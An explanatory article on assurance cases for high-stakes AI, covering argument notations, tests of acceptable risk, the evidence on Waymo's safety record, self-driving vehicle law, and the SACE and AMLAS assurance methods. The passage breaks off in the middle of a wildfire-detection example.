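# Assurance cases for high-stakes AI in health, safety and civil rights

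## What an assurance case is

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. When the property is acceptable safety, engineers call the argument a safety case. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways have written safety cases for decades, mostly because regulators demand them. The method is newer in artificial intelligence (AI), where high-stakes systems read medical scans, steer cars and score benefit claims.

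The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023) gives an often-borrowed definition of a safety case as a structured argument whose evidence provides a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for one particular application in one particular environment. Good test results are therefore not a safety case without an argument that they show the system is safe. A case that holds for one hospital does not carry over to another with different scanners, patients and staff. The ministry also requires contractors to supply diverse kinds of evidence, so that one faulty item does not invalidate the whole argument. They must do engineering work that could uncover counter-evidence, and they must keep revising the case throughout the contract.

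The term "assurance case" extends this to properties other than safety, and a security case is one example. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines an assurance case as a reasoned argument, supported by evidence, that a system, service or organisation "will operate as intended" for a defined use. *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future* (Stroud, 2026) quotes a stricter wording from the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, which requires a "convincing and sound argument", where "sound" means that the premises are all true and the conclusion follows from them. Hardly any real case could be proved sound in this sense. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) points out that nobody can test every path through even moderately sized software, so the arguments give strong support but not proof.

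### Which uses of AI are high-stakes

A use of AI is high-stakes when the system's errors, or the use itself, can injure people or wrongly deny them rights, services or liberty. In health, a tool that ranks hospital scans by urgency can leave a patient with a brain bleed at the back of the queue. In physical safety, a driverless car's braking software can fail to recognise a pedestrian. In civil rights, a model that scores benefit claims for fraud can stop an innocent family's payments.

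An AI system can cause harm even when it works as intended. A face-recognition system that identifies everybody correctly still threatens liberty when police use it at a peaceful protest. The Ministry of Defence addresses a similar problem by requiring contractors to consider the undesired effects of a system's normal functions as well as its failures. The stakes also depend more on how a model is used than on the model itself. The same language model can suggest recipes in one product and summarise drug allergies in another.

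The fraud model is a good reason to prefer the wider term "assurance case" to "safety case". The defence standard's definition of harm lists death, physical or psychological injury, and damage to health. It does not include a stopped payment or a night in a cell, so a competent safety case could leave out both. An agency that wants to argue that its fraud model treats claimants fairly needs an assurance case whose main claim is about fairness.

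### From rules to goals

Early safety laws specified what people had to build. In 1862 the beam of a pumping engine broke at Hartley Colliery and blocked the only mineshaft, and 204 miners suffocated. Parliament then required every seam to have at least two shafts or outlets. Rushby cites this as one of several nineteenth-century laws that prescribed a specific remedy for a specific hazard. An inspector can check such a rule in minutes, but it guards only against the kind of accident that has already happened. By the mid-1970s, in Stroud's account, British workplaces were subject to two centuries' worth of these rules, and legislators were struggling to keep up with new technology.

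In 1972, a government committee under Lord Robens had proposed a different approach, in which whoever creates a risk should be responsible for controlling it and regulations should set goals instead of prescribing methods. The Health and Safety at Work Act followed in 1974. Under goal-based regulation, the regulator sets the outcome, and the operator chooses the means and then has to argue in a safety case that they achieve it. For a scan-ranking tool, a prescriptive rule might be "test the software on at least 1,000 scans", while a goal might be "show that the tool does not delay the treatment of urgent patients", which would leave the hospital to work out how to show this.

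Goal-setting has drawbacks, and prescription has a better record than its critics sometimes admit. Aviation falls between the two. DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, lists 71 objectives for the most critical software. It therefore fixes most of the evidence in advance, but it doesn't state the argument that connects that evidence to safety. As of 2015, Rushby knew of no serious airliner incident that investigators had traced to faulty software rather than to faulty requirements for it. Rushby's main worry about custom-written cases is that few people review them, whereas a whole professional community reviews a shared guideline. Rushby therefore proposes starting most cases from templates that the community has already examined.

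A good record with older technology is weak evidence about a new one, which is a problem for AI. DO-178C lets developers use alternative methods if they explain how those methods meet the safety objectives, but it gives no rationale for its own methods, so developers have no explanation to compare theirs with. Machine learning also makes the older approach harder to follow. Engineers normally trace each safety requirement to the piece of software that fulfils it, but the Ministry of Defence concedes that they may be unable to do this with a learned model. When they cannot, the ministry requires the contractor to supply another argument.

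Safety cases are older than the Robens committee. Britain's nuclear industry wrote them for plant designs after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, and legislation made them compulsory in 1965. These early cases were narratives that described the design and the thinking behind it. In the late 1970s Britain considered buying an American reactor design that relied more heavily on computers, including for emergency shutdown. Engineers found no good way to fit the computers into the narrative, and began to insist on an explicit argument for why the evidence met the goals.

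In 1988 an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. The offshore industry was still working under a permit system that predated the Robens reforms. Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended goal-based safety cases, which offshore operators now have to submit. Stroud dates the original concept to Cullen's report, which is hard to reconcile with the nuclear history, though Piper Alpha may well have made the idea famous. Bishop and Bloomfield's *A Methodology for Safety Case Development* lists military systems, offshore oil, rail and nuclear power as sectors that require explicit cases. Since the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017, which killed 72 people, Britain has also required what amounts to a safety case for higher-risk residential buildings.

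### Claims, reasoning and evidence

For a long time the arguments in these documents were hard to find. In 1995 Wilson, Kelly and McDermid at the University of York reported that industrial safety cases often contained a convincing argument, but that "the onus on discovering the argument was on the reader". Two notations for setting out the argument came into wide use. York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), and the London consultancy Adelard developed Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE).

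Both draw heavily on the work of the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who in the 1950s divided everyday arguments into six elements. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) treats these elements as the common foundation of all safety argument notations. The *claim* is the conclusion, and the *data* are the facts offered for it. The *warrant* is the reason those facts bear on the conclusion, and the *backing* is the support for the warrant. A *qualifier* indicates how strongly the data support the claim ("probably", "in most cases"). A *rebuttal* describes circumstances in which the claim might be false.

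In GSN an author draws the argument as a diagram:

- A rectangle holds a claim, which GSN users call a goal. It has to be a full proposition that could be true or false.
- A parallelogram holds a strategy: a short description of how the smaller claims beneath a goal add up to it.
- A circle holds a solution, meaning a reference to an item of evidence. It makes no claim of its own.
- A context box fixes the scope or defines a term.
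- An oval marked A holds an assumption, a statement the author deliberately leaves unsupported. It applies to everything below the point where it is attached.
- An oval marked J holds a justification, the author's reason for choosing a particular claim or strategy.

Solid arrows show support and hollow ones show context. Loops are not allowed, because a claim in a loop would support itself.

Hawkins starts an assurance case for an insulin pump with the goal that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. Context boxes specify which pump, what counts as routine use, and what "adequately safe" means. The strategy is to address each hazard in the hazard log separately: blood sugar too low, blood sugar too high, and infection. Each hazard gets its own sub-claim, and the author repeats the procedure under each sub-claim until every branch ends in evidence.

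CAE uses fewer symbols and more prose. An argument, which may be long, connects a claim to its support. Stroud lists five kinds of step that CAE users build arguments from. *Decomposition* splits a claim into parts. *Substitution* replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about an equivalent thing. *Concretion* gives a vague term a precise meaning. *Calculation or proof* derives a value. *Evidence incorporation* connects a claim directly to a test result or record. The vocabularies correspond roughly as follows.

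| Role in the argument | GSN | CAE | Toulmin |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the author wants to establish | Goal | Claim | Claim |
| Why the support is enough | Strategy | Argument | Warrant |
| Test results, records, analyses | Solution | Evidence | Data |
| Why that reasoning is acceptable | Justification | Side-warrant | Backing |

Rushby regards Toulmin's influence as unfortunate. Toulmin was interested in fields such as ethics and aesthetics, where people may not agree on the premises, and he gave up the separation between reasoning and subject matter that makes logic checkable. Rushby wants every step between claims to be deductive, so that true sub-claims guarantee the claim above them and any remaining doubt is about the evidence. He admits that it is an open question whether engineers can work to that standard. The proposal suits an aircraft's flight software better than a benefits model,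 because claimants, officials and judges may well disagree about what fairness requires, and an argument about fairness probably needs room for qualifiers and rebuttals.

Neither notation improves the argument it presents. The Safety-Critical Systems Club warns that drawing an argument in GSN does not show that it is true, and the official review of the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod aircraft found that the aircraft's safety case was close to worthless.

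### A small case, and the same case without its argument

Suppose a hospital wants software that checks emergency head scans as they arrive and moves any that appear to show bleeding to the front of the radiologists' queue. Radiologists will still read every scan. The figures below are made up, but a real assurance case would have the same structure.

The top claim is that the tool is acceptably safe for ordering the queue of adult emergency head scans at this hospital. A context note gives the software version and defines "acceptably safe" to mean that the tool moves most scans showing bleeds up the queue and that no patient waits longer than the one-hour limit the hospital had before it adopted the tool. The strategy is to argue separately about the bleeds the tool catches and the bleeds it misses.

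The first sub-claim is that the tool flags at least 95% of scans that show a bleed. The evidence is a test on 2,000 of the hospital's past scans, in which two radiologists had independently marked the bleeds. The second sub-claim is that a radiologist reads every unflagged scan within an hour of its arrival. The evidence is time-stamps from a three-month supervised trial. The assumption is that future patients and scanners will resemble those in the test and the trial, but the case contains no evidence for this. If the hospital buys a different scanner, the assumption may turn out to be false, and the evidence would then no longer support either sub-claim.

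Without the middle step, the case contains only the claim "the tool is acceptably safe" and the evidence "it found 95% of bleeds in a test on 2,000 scans". Readers then have to guess why the figure supports the claim, even though nothing false has been added. One reader might assume that radiologists soon get to the missed bleeds anyway, while another might assume that 95% is better than doctors achieve. If both sign off on the case, they have agreed to different things. Rushby raises this objection to GSN, which lets authors omit the strategy when they think it is obvious.

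The same test result is also compatible with a dangerous tool. If the night staff come to treat the absence of a flag as an all-clear and leave unflagged scans until morning, one bleed in twenty will wait all night, yet the test result will be unchanged. Only the second sub-claim rules this out, and without it the hospital would have had little reason to collect the time-stamps.

Even the full version has a gap. If the tool flags half of all scans, the bleeds it catches wait among many false alarms at the front of the queue. The case needs another sub-claim about how soon radiologists read flagged scans. A reviewer can spot this gap because the strategy is written out, and the part about bleeds the tool catches doesn't cover that wait. Reviewers call a reason for doubt like this a defeater. They may also ask for a confidence argument, which is a separate argument that the evidence is reliable.

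### What an assurance case is not

A *risk assessment*, which estimates how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, is only part of an assurance case. The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), a guide for defence projects, puts an assessment of risk at the core of a safety case, but also calls for evidence that the safety requirements were the right ones, that the system meets them, and that the people in key roles were competent. If a risk assessment of the scan tool rates a missed bleed "unlikely, severe", the hospital has to give its reasons for "unlikely" in the assurance case.

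An *impact assessment* identifies whom a planned system will affect and how, including people who will never operate it. Even a good one can list serious effects without reaching a verdict on the system. An assurance case states a verdict in its top claim and has to support it. Effects identified in the impact assessment often become issues the case must address.

The Ministry of Defence defines a safety *audit* as a systematic, independent examination of whether people did the safety work they had planned and whether the plan was suitable and effective. An assurance case, by contrast, usually comes from the developer or operator, whose interest in getting permission to go ahead is one reason to have auditors.

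A *certificate of compliance* records a decision that a system met a set of criteria. In defence, project teams submit a safety case to the relevant authorities in the hope of obtaining a safety certificate. People tend to assume that a certificate proves more than it does. The Ministry of Defence states that compliance with its standard relieves nobody of their legal obligations. Stroud illustrates the limits of a certificate by asking "is my car roadworthy?" and showing one from April 2026 for the MOT, Britain's annual roadworthiness test. The car passed, although the tester had noted a cracked rear lamp and a nail in one of the tyres under "monitor and repair if necessary".

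## What "acceptably safe" means

The top claim of a safety case is that a system is acceptably safe, but people use "acceptably" in several incompatible ways. The case's author has to choose a definition before anyone gathers evidence, because the definition determines which evidence matters. For the insulin pump, Hawkins defines "adequately safe" to mean that the risk from every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable, so the argument addresses each hazard separately. If the definition were "no more dangerous than injecting insulin by syringe", the case would need injury figures for both pumps and syringes, and fewer dangerous drops in blood sugar could offset more infections. A developer who waits for the results before defining the term can choose whichever definition the system satisfies.

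### Five tests of acceptable risk

A regulator can set a fixed limit on risk and treat any system at or below it as acceptable. Britain's Health and Safety Executive gave the best-known figures in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It set the limit of what is normally tolerable at a yearly chance of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, and called risks below about 1 in a million broadly acceptable. A fixed limit doesn't get looser because people used to do the job badly. But limits on deaths are little help with a delayed diagnosis or a stopped benefit payment, and the limit gives a developer who already meets it no reason to make even a cheap improvement.

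The duty to keep risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) generally requires cheap safety improvements. It comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case about a miner killed when the side of an underground roadway gave way. An employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost in money, time and trouble is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Analysts often write the condition for leaving out a precaution as C > D × B, where C is the cost of the precaution, B is the value of the harm it would prevent, and D is a "disproportion factor" greater than 1. If D is 3, an operator has to spend £2 million to prevent £1 million worth of harm, but not £4 million.

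The law fixes no value for D. The outcome also depends on which precautions the operator thought of, and a very dangerous system can pass if nothing practicable would make it safer. For that reason the Health and Safety Executive combines ALARP with its upper limits. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, want the weighing to cover more than money, so that making a system safer doesn't unjustifiably reduce fairness or human autonomy.

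French railways use a well-known version of the "no worse than current practice" test, which requires a new system to be *globalement au moins aussi bon* (overall at least as good) as the one it replaces. In symbols, R(new) ≤ R(old). This is often the easiest test to apply because the old system has a record, but it is only as demanding as that record. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers often compare AI with human or automated systems that nobody ever formally certified. The word "overall" also allows a new system to be worse for some people if it is better for enough others.

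A competent human is usually a stricter standard than current practice, which includes people who are tired, careless or drunk. Britain has adopted this standard, R(system) ≤ R(competent human), for self-driving vehicles. But R(competent human) is hard to measure, because police forces don't count good drivers' crashes separately.

Medicine mostly weighs benefits against harms. The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, for example, allows risks that are acceptable when weighed against the benefits to the patient. This requires a common scale for things as different as an hour of a radiologist's time and a missed bleed. It works best when the same person gets the benefit and bears the risk, as a patient taking a drug does. A driverless taxi, by contrast, benefits its passengers but also puts pedestrians at risk.

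### The legal test for self-driving vehicles

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and British roads safer than they would be without those vehicles. The Law Commissions, which reviewed the law, had put forward three possible standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. Everyone they consulted wanted self-driving vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about the rest. When the previous government proposed the "competent and careful" standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

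The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft principles, rejects a numerical target. British trials are too small to yield statistically significant crash rates, local crash records are patchy, and crash statistics become available only after the decision to authorise a vehicle. The draft instead contains ten principles, most of them about behaviour, such as following the Highway Code, anticipating hazards and staying within the limits of the vehicle's design. The department reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers. The consultation doesn't support this inference well enough, because a car could drive an examiner's route perfectly and still fail in a situation no examiner had thought of.

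The consultation was due to close in September 2026, and BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, says the final principles will go to Parliament in 2027. The required level of safety is already in statute, but the detail is still in draft. A United Nations regulation, expected to take effect in early 2027 if adopted, sets almost the same standard and also requires a structured safety case.

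The United States has no national equivalent. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is still working out which "behavioral competencies" to require and how to test them, and hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Companies currently face what the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) calls a patchwork of state rules. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill in Congress, would require manufacturers to produce a safety case. The legislation tracker BillTrack50 summarises the test as no "unreasonable risk" of accidents, death or injury. As of June 2026, the bill had passed only a House subcommittee, by 12 votes to 11, according to wtfvote.us' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026).

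The industry already uses similar words. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs most of America's paid driverless taxis, gives its safety case the top-level goal of "absence of unreasonable risk". It divides up the possible hazards and sets acceptance criteria for them before it releases a new version. "Unreasonable" could refer to any of the five tests, so the phrase is not a sixth. Its meaning depends on the acceptance criteria, which Waymo writes.

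### The crash record

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company publishes its crash rates next to an estimate for human drivers in the same areas, and counts every crash regardless of fault.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
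| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

Waymo bases its figures for human drivers on police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, since dense areas have more crashes. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. It makes no such correction for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags, which if anything biases those comparisons against Waymo.

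The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison of driverless Waymo cars and human drivers for 2021 to 2024. Self-driving companies had to report even trivial scrapes in those years, so the researchers counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found 64 driverless Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). The injury crash rate was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

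The results varied a lot by city. IIHS found a rate 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where there was little data, it was 4% higher. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures need not conflict, because they cover different years and kinds of crash, but quoting only one of them will mislead readers.

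### The dispute over the baseline

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) rates per-mile comparisons above raw incident counts, but says their validity depends on how researchers build the benchmark and on where and in what conditions people drive. Critics have challenged Waymo's benchmark on most of these points. In January, before the IIHS study came out, Zipper (2026) collected many of their objections in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*.

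One complaint is that the human figures include drunk, distracted and reckless drivers. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) grants only that being safer than humans is "better than nothing". Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover. Under Britain's draft principles, any human data used should represent unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding drivers, so Waymo's published comparison does not show that its cars would meet the British standard. The cars probably would meet it on injury crashes, at least on the streets where they now drive. To do better than Waymo, careful drivers would need an injury-crash rate less than a fifth of the general one, and careful drivers also get hit by other people.

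Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that comparing Waymo's cars with ordinary human driving was "not apples to apples" because the cars had mostly driven on city streets with limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Leaving freeways out of the human figures largely meets this objection, but the results then don't cover freeway driving.

About half of Waymo's mileage in California is driven without passengers, and an empty car has nobody inside to injure. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found that among fairly serious crashes, someone was hurt in 66% of the human-driven ones and 28% of the driverless ones, but in 44% of the driverless ones where the car had a passenger. Empty cars thus account for about 42% of the gap between 66% and 28%, though trips with passengers may also differ in route and time of day. Empty cars cannot account for the whole difference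 in crash rates, because airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, as Waymo points out, and crashes that set off airbags fell by as much as injury crashes did.

The evidence on deaths is the weakest. When Zipper wrote, Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, although the company was not directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, noted that this rate is worse than the American average of about one death per 80 million miles. One fewer death would have made it better than average, so the comparison is weak evidence either way. Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, thinks a clear answer will take about 2 billion miles. Waymo agrees that it has not yet driven enough to tell.

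Koopman also prefers to count deaths per person rather than per mile, because convenient robotaxis may lead people to travel more. The second outcome in the British Act covers this possibility because it concerns the roads as a whole. At Waymo's current rates, robotaxis would have to drive more than five times as many miles as the human-driven trips they replaced before injury crashes rose, but nobody can yet calculate the equivalent figure for deaths.

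There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than the current mix of human drivers on the streets where Waymo operates. That meets the standard of "no worse than current practice" for injuries. Waymo says the comparison is not meant to establish that its cars are "safe enough", and leaves that claim to its safety case.

### Forty missed cases instead of fifty

The tests can also give different results for the same numbers. Suppose a hospital group sees 100,000 patients a year and its old triage process misses 50 urgent cases. A new AI tool misses 40, but in a minority group that makes up 10% of the patients, misses rise from 5 to 9.

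The old process missed 50 cases per 100,000 patients both in the minority group (5 out of 10,000) and among everyone else (45 out of 90,000). With the tool, the rate falls to about 34 for everyone else but rises to 90 for the minority group. We assume for now that the rise is not due to chance, though this is doubtful with counts this small.

| Test | Result for the tool |
|---|---|
| Fixed limit, say 60 misses per 100,000 | Passes overall (40), fails for the minority group (90) |
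| As low as reasonably practicable | Fails if an affordable change would prevent more misses |
| No worse than current practice | Passes overall, fails for the minority group |
| As safe as a competent human | Unknown |
| Benefits outweigh harms | Passes if every missed case counts the same |

The hospitals could keep the old process for the minority group and use the tool for everyone else. They would then miss 5 + 31 = 36 cases, four fewer than with the tool alone, and neither group would be worse off than before. Using the tool for everybody therefore fails the ALARP test unless the cost of running both processes is grossly disproportionate to the benefit of catching those four cases. If sorting patients by group is unlawful or offensive, the hospitals need to look for another remedy, such as a second reading of borderline cases. They would not have known to look for one from the total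 alone.

The hospitals can't apply the competent-human test because they don't know how many cases careful clinicians with enough time would miss. The fifty misses were recorded under the old process, with its night shifts and backlogs. If those clinicians would miss 30, the tool does worse than they would.

The tool prevents 14 misses in the majority group and adds 4 in the minority group, so its benefits outweigh its harms unless an extra miss in the minority counts for more than three and a half times as much as one prevented in the majority. Some people will reject this weighing altogether because they think one group should not be harmed for another's benefit. Britain's draft principles for vehicles similarly tell developers to avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". An 80% rise in risk for one group while everyone else's falls would be hard to reconcile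 with that. RoSPA, the British accident-prevention charity, has also warned that aggregate comparisons with human drivers can hide important differences. An author who defines "acceptably safe" by the total alone ignores discrimination, however it is measured.

### When the operating context changes

At a hospital where the minority group makes up half of the patients, the same tool would miss about 62 cases per 100,000 patients if each group's miss rate stayed the same, against 50 under the old process. It would then fail "no worse than current practice" even on the total. This happens once the group makes up more than about 28% of patients. The claim would still be true at the original hospitals.

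A claim can also fail because the human baseline varies by place. In Waymo's figures, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. A hypothetical fleet with 3 per million in both cities would be much safer than human drivers in San Francisco but more dangerous than those in Phoenix. Britain's draft principles therefore call for data on human drivers from comparable locations and circumstances.

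More often the system itself performs worse in new conditions. In 2026 Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended its freeway service after its cars drove through construction zones at high speed, as Claims Journal reports. Good results on city streets gave no evidence of how the cars would handle that hazard. The results also include little driving in snow, because the cities in Waymo's comparison get very little.

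The context also includes the software version. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases, which gives more precise estimates but assumes that the newest release is no worse than the old ones. Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update. If they did this every time, they might never collect enough miles to draw a conclusion, so a case for a new release has to rest partly on tests done before it reaches the road.

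### Who may set the threshold

Engineers can estimate how many cases a tool will miss in each group, but they have no special authority to decide whether 14 fewer misses in one group justify 4 more in another. The developer is even less suited to decide, because a lower safety standard gets its product to market sooner.

In Britain, Parliament set the required level of safety for self-driving vehicles, the transport secretary turns it into principles after a public consultation, and the company has to show that its vehicle meets them. The Department for Transport commissioned six public workshops, where people moderately supported Parliament's "careful and competent" standard. They liked it more once they understood that it was a higher standard than the average driver meets, though many found the phrase ambiguous.

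The American bill would leave much more to the manufacturer, which could certify its own safety case, according to a legal analysis reported by Smart Cities Dive. In testimony to Congress, Brooks (2026) objected that the draft would allow commercial deployment without "even minimal safety evaluation by federal authorities". Self-certification could work if the law or the regulator set the threshold in enough detail for outsiders to check the result. With a test as loose as "unreasonable risk", the manufacturer would both set the threshold and judge whether it had met it.

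Most hospital software has no statutory limit on missed cases, so someone local has to decide how many are too many. Habli and colleagues want the argument to show how affected stakeholders, or representatives such as regulators, can understand and accept the trade-offs. A stricter version would require terms that nobody affected could reasonably reject. For the triage tool, that means consulting patients from the minority group before the hospitals adopt it, and giving them the figures 5 and 9 as well as 50 and 40.

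## From hazards to evidence about the model

Once someone has decided what "acceptably safe" means, engineers have to connect that decision to test results for a particular model. Hazards arise in the whole system and its surroundings, but most tests measure only the model. If a car's image-recognition software misses a stop sign, for example, whether the car crashes also depends on its speed, its brakes and the traffic at the junction.

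The University of York has published two methods that divide up this work. SACE covers the whole system, and AMLAS covers any part built with machine learning. Each consists of a series of activities and a set of argument patterns, which are templates of claims with blanks for a particular system's details. Both methods suit models with one defined purpose, such as image classifiers, but general-purpose models need a different kind of case.

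### SACE: the system and its surroundings

Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, start from the claim that an autonomous system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life, taking the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given. Their pattern then splits this into two claims, that the system is safe inside the operating context its developers defined and that it remains safe when it is outside that context.

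The developers of a self-driving car, for example, first describe its operating context: what the car may do without a human, the roads, weather and traffic it will drive in, and the scenarios it will meet there. They also have to explain why they think the description is adequate, because if it leaves out snow, nobody will look for the hazards of snow.

The next task is to find the hazardous scenarios. SACE includes an analysis of the system's decisions, because an autonomous car can cause a crash even when every part is working, for example by misjudging whether it has time to turn across an oncoming lorry. The developers also need a confidence argument for this step, because a case that misses a hazard is not much use, however well it deals with the others.

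They then write a *safe operating concept*, which specifies how the system must behave so that the hazardous scenarios don't end in harm. For the hazard "car enters a junction without stopping", the concept might require the car to halt at every stop sign, from any legal speed, on wet or dry roads.

The developers derive safety requirements from the concept and assign them to parts of the design. At each level, they can show directly that the design meets a requirement, or break the requirement into smaller ones and show that the next level down meets those, or do both. They also have to check whether the design has created new ways to fail. For example, if one computer recognises signs and another controls the brakes, a correct detection can arrive too late. Tests at each level then provide the evidence.

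The second half of the claim concerns operation outside the context. This can be planned, as when a human takes over the driving, or unplanned, as when fog comes down. The developers have to show that the car detects the boundary, crosses it safely in both directions, and has a strategy for minimising risk outside the context.

SACE covers only developers' work before deployment, and only one system at a time. It leaves legal and ethical questions to other guidance, and Habli and colleagues' BIG argument is meant to cover them.

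### AMLAS: six claims about a model

SACE stops at requirements for subsystems. When a component is a trained model, developers can continue with AMLAS, which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. According to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian emergency-braking system, the full process produces 34 items of safety evidence, which support six main claims.

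| Stage | What the developers claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The component meets the safety requirements that the system places on it, in the defined environment | Descriptions of the system, environment and component, plus all the later stages |
| Model requirements | The model's measurable targets capture the intent of those safety requirements | Expert review or simulation |
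| Data | The data are good enough to build and test the model | Data requirements, reasons for them, and checks against them |
| Training | The type of model and the way of building it are suitable | Development log and internal tests |
| Verification | The model meets its targets on data that played no part in its development | Independent tests, sometimes mathematical proof |
| Deployment | The system still meets its safety requirements with the model installed | Integration tests |

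In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) work through the stages for software that finds stop signs in a car's video feed. They start with how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent driver. They divide that number by the number of signs the car will pass in that distance to get the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. If the car may miss one sign per 1,000 miles and passes 500 in that distance (invented figures), the acceptable chance is 1 in 500.

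The camera takes many pictures of each sign, so the software has many chances to spot it. The engineers use the frame rate, the car's top speed and its braking distance on a bad road to work out in how many frames the software must detect the sign, and from how far away. In the worked example, the software has to detect a stop sign in 95% of frames taken within 80 metres of it, report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

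We can judge these numbers only alongside the design of the rest of the car. At 30 frames a second, a 1% false-detection rate allows up to 18 phantom stop signs a minute. The car can tolerate that if its decision software waits for several detections in a row before braking, but if it brakes at the first one, other drivers will repeatedly hit it from behind.

The second stage turns these requirements into something that machine-learning engineers can measure. Paterson and colleagues replace all three with a minimum of 0.90 for "mean average precision", a standard score that combines missed objects, false detections and badly placed boxes. The model has to reach that score across set ranges of rain, fog, glare, lighting, obstruction and damage to the sign. Relying on one score is a weak point in the example, because a model could miss more signs and still reach 0.90 by placing its boxes better.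 Paterson and colleagues themselves warn that a single number can rarely represent safety. They do require the developers to show that a model scoring 0.90 satisfies the original requirements, but this is hard to show with an average.

The data then have to be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. In the example, the images come from Germany, so the developers have to remove signs that don't exist on British roads. They also have too few images of heavy rain, so they add synthetic ones, and the case then depends on how realistic those are. Completeness is the hardest of the four because the listed weather, lighting and damage conditions give 1,728 combinations, and the data should cover every one that can occur in practice.

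During training, the developers record each design decision and the reason for it, and test candidate models on internal data. Verification then requires data the developers have not seen, and the testers choose hard cases such as a half-hidden sign in fog at dusk. For some small models, engineers can also prove mathematically that simulated fog below a certain level will not change the model's answer on any image in the verification set. The proof doesn't cover other images, and the techniques don't yet scale to many of the networks that industry uses. A failure at any stage can send the developers back to an earlier one.

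### Why accuracy is not enough

Suppose two detectors each find the stop sign in 95% of frames. A car doing 30 miles per hour covers the last 80 metres before a sign in about six seconds, and its camera takes about 180 frames in that time. The first detector misses nine frames at random for every sign. The second detects nineteen of every twenty signs in every frame, but misses the other, which is faded or partly behind a tree, in all 180. Despite the equal accuracy, the car with the first detector stops at every sign, while the car with the second drives through one in twenty.

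The safety requirement asks the software to detect "any stop sign" in 95% of frames, but doesn't say whether the 95% applies to each sign separately. An engineer who thinks only about the score may never notice the ambiguity, whereas thinking about the hazard would lead them to choose the per-sign reading.

Accuracy also counts all errors equally. If fire covers one pixel in a thousand of a satellite image, a program that never reports a fire still classifies 99.9% of the pixels correctly. Paterson and colleagues therefore distinguish performance claims from safety claims, which depend on the system around the model, that system's surroundings and the hazards present there.

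### The wildfire alert

Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues (2023), in *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection*, applied AMLAS to a neural network that looks for wildfires from orbit. Eight small satellites would photograph Oregon, and the network would run on board so that a satellite could send a short text alert to the ground instead of a large image. The paper describes the result as the first fully developed safety case for a machine-learning component, although *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* had already presented one for emergency braking.

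The system safety assessment identified two hazards: the emergency services miss a fire, or they go to a fire that doesn't exist. The engineers wrote four requirements for the system and assigned three of them to the model.

| Hazard | Requirement for the whole system | Requirement for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Missed fire | Locate a fire within 200 m | Mark no point 6 pixels (180 m) or more outside the real fire |
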